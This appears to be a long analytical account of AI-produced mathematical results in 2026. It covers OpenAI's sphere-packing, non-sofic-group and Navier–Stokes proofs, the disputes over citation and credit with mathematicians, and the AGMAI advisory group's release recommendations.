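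The figure also leaves out the problems Astra didn't solve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes a comment by Noam Brown of OpenAI that the company had tried other major problems without success, and had not spent much on each. Senén Barro, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, compares the announcement to a lottery winner mentioning the price of the winning ticket but not the price of the others.

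OpenAI also gave no comparison with models that people could already use. Within a day, Levent Alpöge solved five of the ten problems with Anthropic's Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Mowshowitz points out that choosing the right problems is easier once somebody has shown a model can solve them. That is a fair defence of Astra, but OpenAI could have run Sol on the same problems with the same budget before announcing. Without that comparison, readers could not tell how much of the achievement was due to the new model and how much to OpenAI's decision to try.

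Some specialists received drafts before the release but had little time to read them. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of the quantum result in 2016. OpenAI sent him its proof a couple of days before the announcement, and he had not looked at it by the time the news came out. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the write-up spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step without comment. He presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but this didn't help him understand why the approach worked.

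### Sphere packing and a paper from 2016

The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that identical balls can fill without overlapping. In a large number of dimensions d, the best general upper limit had been about 2^(−0.599d) since 1978. OpenAI's model lowered it to about 2^(−0.604d). In 1,000 dimensions, this makes the limit roughly forty times smaller, leaving aside less important terms in the formula.

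The proof uses a method developed by Dmitry Gorbachev and, independently, by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. The method uses functions that are never positive at distances of 1 or more and whose Fourier transforms (their descriptions as combinations of waves) are never negative. Every suitable function gives an upper limit on the density of a packing, and the aim is to find the lowest such limit. The model proved that no such function can give a better exponent than 0.604 in high dimensions, and constructed functions that reach it.

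The problem is hard because the function and its Fourier transform have to meet their conditions at the same time. When the function depends only on distance from the centre, another operation, the Mellin transform, simplifies the relation between them. After a Mellin transform, taking the Fourier transform amounts to replacing a variable t by −t and multiplying by a known factor. The model used this to bound a single function along both edges of a strip in the complex plane, then used those bounds to control the function inside the strip.

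Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised the Mellin step. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), he writes that it had already appeared prominently in Section 5 of a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. OpenAI had not cited that paper, which was the first result when Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform". An hour later, OpenAI's announcement had replaced it as the top result.

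The 2016 paper is indeed missing from both the original manuscript's sphere-packing chapter and the account of how the ideas arose. But Miller overstates the case when he writes that OpenAI presented the Mellin step as its first innovation. In the manuscript, OpenAI calls the underlying formula standard and cites a 1971 textbook and a reference work for it. It also cites two other papers that Miller co-wrote. According to Miller, somebody had already applied the formula to this same class of functions, which readers could not learn from the manuscript. The Mellin step is also only the start of the proof, before the estimates that rule out a better exponent and the construction that reaches 0.604. Miller was deeply impressed by the result.

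Miller also infers that OpenAI must have trained its models on the 2016 paper, because he sees no other explanation for the similarity. That is likely, but a model could also have reached the same step from the textbook formula. The case for citing the paper is the same either way, because mathematicians cite earlier work they find after finishing a proof as well as work they used in it.

### The non-sofic group and the work of Kun and Thom

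In algebra, a group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the moves of a Rubik's cube, together with a rule for combining them. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999. Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic, and nobody had found one that wasn't.

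The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, explains how the new proof uses his research. The proof begins by assuming that a particular group is sofic, which means that finite imitations of it exist. Part of this group has a strong form of rigidity known as property (T). In a 2016 paper, Kun proved that a finite imitation of such a rigid part breaks up, after negligible changes, into separate expanders, which are networks so well connected that cutting off a large piece requires severing many links. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, proved that if a good imitation sits on a single expander, any group that commutes with the rigid part must itself have good finite approximations.

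Kun's theorem produces many expanders, but the 2019 theorem of Kun and Thom needs just one. OpenAI's model found a way to match up the separate expanders and extract one to which the 2019 theorem applies. The rigid part commutes with a copy of Thompson's group V, an infinite group that does not have the approximations the theorem requires. This contradiction shows that the original group is not sofic. Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

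Here OpenAI did cite the earlier work. According to the Rényi Institute, the manuscript names both theorems as the main inputs to this part of the proof. Mathematicians also built on the result quickly. Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* lists two papers from August, one by Kun and Thom that strengthens part of the argument and one in which Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge constructs another non-sofic group.

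### "No progress" for a decade

The dispute over the non-sofic group was about the web page, where OpenAI had written that all ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Most readers would take this to mean that research had stalled, and it had not. Kun and Thom's theorem was seven years old. In sphere packing, five researchers had conjectured the exact rate in 2020, as OpenAI acknowledged in the manuscript, and its model proved the conjecture. OpenAI's sentence can be defended if "main result" is read very strictly, because nobody had found a non-sofic group before and nobody had improved the general sphere-packing exponent since 1978.

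Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI changed the sentence to make it more accurate. The magazine also quotes "long-standing open problem", which is not in the original announcement and so probably comes from the revised one. If so, OpenAI still described the problems as old but no longer claimed that nobody had made progress on them. Quartz (2026) had reported only that the problems had been unsolved for ten years or more, which was true. OpenAI could have written the same thing from the start, and the announcement would still have been impressive.

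### Misconduct or careless publicity

Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others", and that the pattern seemed systematic and pointed to research misconduct. In his statement of 3 August, he was more cautious about motive. He considered two explanations, that OpenAI was careless about citations or that its models cannot find the right ones, and wrote that he would like to believe the second. He had also stopped reading after the second page, so he had evidence of one missing citation and reason to suspect more.

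The result stunned Fournier-Facio until he studied it as he would a human's paper and saw how much it drew on existing ideas. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the manuscript, and he blamed a "big PR machine" for trying to make the result sound as impressive as possible. The documents support this explanation for the non-sofic group, since the manuscript credited Kun and Thom while the web page made it sound as if they had achieved nothing. But it doesn't explain the sphere-packing chapter, where the omission was in the manuscript itself.

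OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the manuscript, in line with normal academic practice, and Weisstein dates a revision to 6 August. Authors often add references after colleagues write to them, so OpenAI deserves credit for making a correction within a week. But nobody had accused it of publishing false theorems, and the standards it invoked include acknowledging earlier work. Miller had found no contact address for the project and had received no reply by 16 August.

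The evidence supports a charge of poor scholarship in one chapter and a misleading sentence in the publicity. It does not establish misconduct, which normally requires intent or recklessness. Scientific American's headline attributes the accusation to "experts", but only Miller makes it in the article. OpenAI still had little excuse for the missing citation, because a specialist found the problem within two pages. In May, nine experts checked the proof before publication and supplied much of its history in the process. In August, Lean made such a review unnecessary for establishing correctness, but it does not check citations.

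Thom later asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on his ChatGPT conversations or had access to them. In the months before the announcement, he and a colleague had used ChatGPT to discuss extensions of his work with Kun. Sellke replied, "that did not happen," according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* In September, after OpenAI had given a more guarded answer to a similar question from other mathematicians, Thom called Sellke's denial misleadingly broad. A model could have found the proof from the published theorems alone, so the proof's similarity to Thom's work is weak evidence that the model used his conversations. Thom was suspicious because most specialists had considered other approaches more promising. Only OpenAI has the records that could show whether he was right.

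## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 and the dispute over credit

In September 2026 two more mathematicians asked OpenAI whether its models had learned from their private sessions. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year working on equations that describe fluids, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Just before midnight on 7 September they published three results and a statement by Buckmaster about how OpenAI had treated them. The next morning OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize.

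OpenAI's proof is correct, and Lean has checked it. Mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the question they cared about. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the company came to attempt the problem and what it said to him afterwards.

### What the Millennium problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the velocity at each point, the main equation is

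∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves along. The right side lists the three things that accelerate it: differences in the pressure p, friction inside the fluid (ν is its viscosity), and an outside force f, such as gravity. Friction evens out differences in speed, but the term (u·∇)u can sharpen them. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the sharpening could overcome friction enough to make the speed somewhere in the fluid infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. A real fluid consists of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

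The official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman 2022, first issued in 2000), asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that, in unlimited space and with no outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever. A smooth flow has no jumps or kinks, however many times one differentiates it. Statement B makes the same claim for flows that repeat at regular intervals in space. Statements C and D claim breakdown in these two settings respectively, meaning that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution with the required properties lasts for ever.

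Fefferman offered the choice to give "reasonable leeway to solvers". But A forbids an outside force and C allows one, so they are not opposites and could both be true. Solutions might always stay smooth without a force, while a carefully chosen force could still make one blow up.

### Starting from the flow and working back to the force

OpenAI's model proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid at rest that begins to move under a smooth force and forms a vortex, which spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

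Finding a force to match a blow-up is easy, because any flow whose speed becomes infinite satisfies the equation if the force is defined as whatever is needed to balance the two sides. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which Fefferman's rules forbid. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) point out that OpenAI's force is also just the term needed to balance the equation. The hard part was finding a flow for which that term stays smooth.

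The growth rates in their paper show roughly how much has to cancel. Whenever the time left before the blow-up shrinks by a factor of 100, the vortex core becomes 10 times narrower and the fluid moves slightly more than 10 times faster. Its acceleration therefore grows about 1,000-fold, and the other terms have to grow with it, leaving almost nothing for the outside force to supply. The core's energy per unit of volume rises about 100-fold, but its volume falls nearly 1,000-fold, so its total energy falls as it spins faster.

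Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University soon rewrote the argument for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covers the vortex, which is symmetrical about an axis. On its own, the vortex leaves a remainder that is far too large. The second stage adds small, rapid ripples to the flow. Their velocities average zero, but their effect on the flow's momentum does not, because it depends on products of velocities. (In the same way, sin x averages zero over a full cycle, but its square averages one half.) The ripples can therefore cancel the vortex's remainder on average, leaving a smaller error that further rounds of correction reduce again.

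Lei and Ren called OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claimed no original mathematics in that paper. By 27 November they had also written *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), which replaces several parts of the original construction with simpler ones. So in addition to the Lean check, outside specialists have rebuilt and improved the proof.

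### The strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Most specialists were looking for a blow-up without an outside force. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, concentrated on the force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their method, which stacks infinitely many layers of fluid motion. No layer blows up on its own, and each needs only a smooth force, but together they produce a blow-up. By 2023 the pair had used this method on a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no friction. But the combined force from all the layers was not smooth, so the result did not meet the standard of the Millennium problem.

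Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this programme and, with a lot of help from language models, made the force smooth. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for the underlying work. Fefferman was thrilled with OpenAI's result, and he also called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that OpenAI's manuscript places its construction in a line of research that includes theirs. The main text of OpenAI's web page names neither of them, though it names Navier, Stokes and Jean Leray, who worked on the equations in the 1930s. The same thing had happened with the non-sofic group in August, when the credit was in the manuscript, where specialists could find it, but not in the announcement, which had a much larger audience.

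### Is the forced version a loophole?

Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that OpenAI settled the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but says "the most important problem is unsolved" (Howlett, 2026, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). He says most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, without a specially designed outside force. Córdoba disagrees that the force is artificial, since every fluid we know of is under some outside force.

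The paper by Constantin and colleagues, posted nine days after OpenAI's announcement, supported Silvestre's side with a theorem. It concerns forces that are "real analytic", meaning that their values in any small region fix their values everywhere. An analytic force that is zero in one region is therefore zero everywhere, whereas a merely smooth force can be zero in one region and act in another. The paper shows that under an analytic force, including no force at all, the flow before the blow-up is analytic too. OpenAI's flow is symmetrical about an axis in a small core around the singular point, and an analytic flow with that property has to be symmetrical throughout. The paper also proves that a fully symmetrical flow with OpenAI's growth rates never blows up. If the force were zero near the singular point, there would be no blow-up.

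The theorem is narrower than Howlett's conclusion that OpenAI's method can never solve the full problem. It rules out constructions that have both the symmetrical core and those growth rates, so it might not apply to a flow without the symmetry. Lei and Ren also show that an arbitrarily small force is enough if it has the right shape and the fluid is already moving in the right way, but the construction still fails without any force.

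Howlett also writes that the language model found the loophole and exploited it. But according to OpenAI, its staff suggested statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so people had directed some of the agents to the forced version. The official rules allowed this, and OpenAI names both the force and the statements on its web page, but only after an opening in which it announces a solution to the whole problem without mentioning a force. Mentioning the force there would have answered most of the complaint.

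In November, Lei and Ren listed an announcement by Alpöge and Buckmaster of blow-up from smooth starting data with no force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's flow repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, a different mechanism from OpenAI's vortex. If the proof holds, it answers the question Silvestre had in mind.

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Clay would not have paid it yet in any case, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as Popular AI points out.

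### From 15 August to 9 September

The two efforts overlapped for less than a week. All dates are in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean and begin turning it into something readable |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen, and launches its agents |
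| 5 September | The agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the launch |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair; Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI speaks twice with Buckmaster |
| 7 September | At 11:58 p.m. in New York, the pair publish their papers and Buckmaster's statement |
| 8 September | OpenAI briefs reporters and publishes its proof; Bubeck gives his account and apologises for one remark; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports him |
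| 9 September | OpenAI issues a stronger denial about user data |

The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem and believed they had a blow-up for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not solved the Millennium problem. Bubeck says he learned this only when he spoke to Buckmaster on 6 September, after OpenAI had its own proof.

Both sides published in a hurry. Buckmaster and Alpöge had meant to spend weeks on a readable version of their work, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". But they released Lean files with the papers, so anyone could check the results immediately. OpenAI described its proof to reporters before releasing it. TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, written before that release, objects that journalists had files for only one of the two claims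 they were reporting. The delay was short, since OpenAI's web page of the same day offers both the manuscript and the Lean version, and Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) gives 8 September as the release date of the 166-page manuscript. OpenAI could have avoided the objection by publishing the proof before calling reporters.

### What the agents did and what people did

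OpenAI disclosed much more about this search than it had about the ten results of August. It ran groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and on some easier ones. The agents could use a stored copy of the internet and run code. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up of the Euler equations with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once.

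The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens (words or parts of words), out of roughly 300 billion for everything OpenAI tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The actual figure depends on what the internal model costs to run, which OpenAI did not say.

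In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". But staff chose the problems, divided the variants among groups, moved resources after the Euler success, used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the search. Bubeck also said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so his phrase is defensible if it refers to mathematical ideas. However, it leaves out how much staff managed the search, and readers could easily take it to mean that someone had just typed in the problem and waited.

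### Two accounts of the same week

Buckmaster has said he is not accusing anyone and does not know whether OpenAI used his data. His statement still raised four questions, and OpenAI has responded to all of them.

| Question | Buckmaster | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rumour direct the effort? | OpenAI turned to the forced version after hearing about the pair's work | The rumour prompted the launch, but agents tried every version | Both agree on the launch. OpenAI denies taking the method. Outsiders cannot check without dated prompts |
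| Did Codex sessions reach the model through training? | He does not know, and got no answer when he asked | Unlikely, then "impossible" for the previous two months | OpenAI denies it. Outsiders cannot check |
| Did OpenAI want to exclude Alpöge? | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship | Only from a paper about OpenAI's own proof | Both agree about OpenAI's proof. Bubeck denies the rest |
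| Did Bubeck threaten Buckmaster? | He asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career | It was a very poor choice of words, which he withdrew | Both agree on the gist of the remark. They dispute its intent, which outsiders cannot check |

### What a rumour can give away

Altman confirmed that OpenAI tried the problem because of rumours about Anthropic's models. Such a rumour is useful even if it is false, because a company with a strong new model has many famous problems to choose from and doesn't know which it can solve. Hearing that someone else has solved one suggests that it is worth spending several million dollars on an attempt. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough to make someone set agents looking for it.

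When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, he thought word of his approach might have reached the company, because hardly anyone else was working on the forced version. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports his belief that OpenAI already had a team on Navier–Stokes and turned to forcing once it knew about the pair.

OpenAI could have arrived at the forced version without any hint. The official problem has four parts, two of which allow a force, so a team that assigned agents to every part would have covered it. The Euler results also support OpenAI's claim to have worked independently. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a force and a symmetrical, rotating flow. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), OpenAI's Euler construction uses no force and repeatedly adds small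 oscillations and corrections to earlier solutions. However, Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly.

The dates of the prompts matter most here. Buckmaster says OpenAI's staff told him on the calls that their work had started with the unforced problem. OpenAI states on its web page that the agents received all the variants, but not when each group received its own. The suspicion is much weaker if some agents had statements C and D on 1 September, before OpenAI knew who was behind the rumour, but it remains reasonable if those prompts came later in the week. OpenAI offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used, and publishing them with their dates would let everyone else judge whether the suspicion is justified.

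### How private drafts could influence a model

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI wrote on its web page that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

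These sentences are compatible because user data can influence a result in two ways. A person or an agent could open a stored session and read it while working on the problem, and this is what OpenAI denies. The company could also have trained the model on the session beforehand, after removing names, addresses and other identifying details. That protects the user's privacy but leaves the mathematics in place. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts such text better or gives better answers. Afterwards the model may contain no copy of the draft and still be slightly more likely to try its approach. Nobody would have looked anything up, and the agents could not report the draft's influence.

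"Helped improve" could also mean something much weaker. A company can learn from which answers its users accept or reject, and a model might get better at this branch of mathematics in general without learning any particular step. OpenAI did not say which kind of improvement it meant.

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the pair's sessions depends on their account types and settings. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Neither side has said publicly which plans or settings applied. The timing makes direct copying less likely, because the breakthrough came only 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, which left little time to collect and prepare the decisive sessions. Copying remains possible, however, because the company was still training the model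 during the search.

On 9 September OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a firmer answer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company as saying it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the year-long project, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. The gap matters less because the pair's early work mostly extended ideas that any model could have learned from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers.

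It is still odd that OpenAI could not rule this out on Tuesday but called it impossible by Wednesday evening. The company may have checked its records in between, or its first answer may have covered a longer period. It has not published its evidence for either answer. Someone with access could search the training data for passages from the pair's drafts. Finding none would nearly settle the matter. A match would be harder to interpret, because the model might have arrived at the same approach without those passages.

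Noam Brown of OpenAI also wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he added that the company's monitoring systems had previously run only on released products, not during evaluations like this one. OpenAI says monitoring was in place throughout the Navier–Stokes search. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the pair's work, though the pair cannot confirm that it did not.

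### The calls of 6 September

In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that OpenAI would share everything and that "all the academic accolades" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. At that point he thought that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster then spoke to Bubeck and another OpenAI employee without Alpöge. Bubeck says that Alpöge refused repeated requests to join.

Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* summarises the two offers Buckmaster describes. In the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish the Navier–Stokes result a day later. In the second, Buckmaster would write a paper on the Navier–Stokes proof without Alpöge, crediting OpenAI's model. He declined both. Bubeck agrees that they discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten proof, and says he remarked during that discussion that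 "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work.

The two accounts are closer on this question than the headlines suggest, since in both the second offer concerns OpenAI's proof. A company has an obvious reason not to give a competitor's employee access to its unreleased technology. Bubeck also says he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because Alpöge and Buckmaster had admitted to using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof. Buckmaster insists that the collaboration was purely personal. But the offer was strange, because neither Alpöge nor Buckmaster had contributed to OpenAI's proof, and Buckmaster had not seen it. Authors are usually the people who did the work, so there was no case for including either of them, and Bubeck's reason for treating them differently was commercial.

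The conversation then turned hostile. Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed, and he says Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says he had been facing slander and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he asked why anyone would risk their career over them. He says he took the remark back immediately, and he apologised deeply for it in his post of 8 September. The remark was ambiguous, but it came from a senior figure at a company that supplies Buckmaster's research tools, so Buckmaster had reason to take it as a threat even if Bubeck did not mean it as one.

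Less than half an hour after Bubeck's post, Altman wrote that Bubeck and everyone else involved had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". This fits poorly with the apology. It also adds little evidence about what Bubeck said, because although Altman had spent much of the weekend talking to the team, neither account places him on the calls.

Within two weeks, 25 Fields Medal winners had protested about AI companies' push into mathematics. TNW noted that no independent process had tested either account of the dispute over credit. No inquiry, review of OpenAI's logs or settlement appears to have become public since.

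## The October 2026 release of hundreds of proofs and the mathematicians' advisory group

While mathematicians were still arguing about the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced many other results, but gave no details. It asked mathematicians how it should publish them. A group of nine replied with detailed public advice on 29 September 2026, and a week later OpenAI released papers on 372 problems in a single day. Because the advice came first, anyone can compare it with what OpenAI did.

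### Nine mathematicians and an invitation from OpenAI

In September mathematicians circulated a protest called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 of them had endorsed by the 22nd. OpenAI responded by approaching a few prominent mathematicians about an external advisory board. *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (AGMAI, 2026) explains that these mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead and invite others to join. The group, AGMAI, introduced itself on 21 September. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it and helps with legal, technical and press matters.

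AGMAI's members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers and Wood both checked the unit-distance proof in May. The group takes no payment, publishes its recommendations on its website and offers them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. It has no power over companies' decisions.

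Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members signed nothing limiting what they may say in public or whom they may consult, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". Those requirements are understandable, because the members need to know something about unpublished results to give useful advice on them. But confidentiality also means outsiders can judge the group only by what it publishes.

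Hairer had supported the September protest, which called on mathematicians and companies to deal with these problems urgently, and he thought it would be hypocritical to back out at the first chance to talk. He also thought that mathematicians who refused to tell OpenAI how to do better could hardly complain afterwards about its "abject levels of scholarship". Questions about credit and priority would not go away if mathematicians ignored the companies, and a refusal would have made it easy for OpenAI to portray them as luddites.

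None of this required Hairer to believe OpenAI was sincere, and he wrote that people could legitimately question its motives. He expected AI companies to spin whatever the group said and knew they could ignore it. He also acknowledged that nine people could not represent a profession with such varied and strongly held views.

In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi wondered whether advising AI companies was worth the effort. If the companies had cared about meeting academic standards, he argued, they could easily have hired academics to help. Readers of Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) argued about whether mathematicians had any leverage. One wrote that even a boycott by every academic in the world would barely affect the companies' income. Another replied that a company that rushes to compete with its own customers gives all of them a reason to leave.

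Buzzi has a point, since OpenAI already employed mathematicians who knew how to cite a paper. But even if a company ignores public advice, others can use that advice to judge the company's actions.

### The advice of 29 September

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by objecting that some companies were trying advanced problems on models that other scientists could not use. The group asked them to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The rest of the statement advises companies that continue anyway. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the statement, liked that the objection came before the advice.

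The group had asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results, and received more than 600 replies. It says that a "clear plurality", not necessarily a majority, supported its recommendations. The recommendations are based on three principles. A company with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody understands the results yet, the company must take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand them, and should help pay for that work. Mathematicians, rather than the company, should direct the work.

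When a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual preprint, journal submission, and talks. For proofs that nobody yet understands, it asks the company to do the following.

1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the same ideas independently. Rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper.
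2. Deposit the papers in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of later changes. Do not treat the release as marketing.
3. Publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result.
4. Formalise the proofs as far as possible, and state clearly how much of each one has a formal version.
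5. Explain how AI came to be used on each problem. For a large batch, also explain how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

The first item would have settled the August dispute over Stephen Miller's uncited paper on sphere packing. The fifth is a request for the denominator, which was missing in May and August.

AGMAI also wanted companies to fund efforts to understand the results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who receives the money. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, gives grants and conferences as examples. The last part of the statement concerns fair access to powerful models. In Capucci's summary, companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models than by solving problems themselves.

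A reader of Woit's blog objected to demands for this much disclosure. He argued that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to explain how an idea came to them. Woit, who had proposed that mathematicians adopt the disclosure standards of experimental science, replied that he was not concerned about reproducibility. He said mathematicians needed to know how these tools got their results to decide how to deal with them.

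The objection holds if the only question is whether the theorem is true, but a company's claims about its model need experimental evidence.

### What OpenAI released on 6 October

OpenAI announced the release on X, saying it had consulted AGMAI and "drawn on their advice". In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems in the files OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The problems included 90 of the 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Most were general proofs, the kind of result that Gowers had been relieved not to see in May.

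The most celebrated one concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all sit on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge, which became narrower higher up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so this also rules out real parts below 1/8, and a quarter of the strip is now known to be empty. (A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.)

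Under the new bound, the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10^80 that is about 10^70, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10^40. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that such a strong result could be proved without also proving the full hypothesis. The proof is 199 pages, but the formal statement in Lean takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to contain the kind of mistranslation that made Erdős problem 124 too easy.

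Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments from mathematicians in the first few days. Tim Santens had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another borrowed from a different field, in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Two papers that rely on the trick, one of them his own, also appeared there. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes a profession split between excitement at the results and alarm about peer review and the value of graduate study.

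Few of the results had any practical use. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The classical method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. All else being equal, the saving on a billion data points would be less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson answered complaints about this by saying that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find other things to do with them, some of them useful.

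### 372 problems, 722 papers and 4,000 attempts
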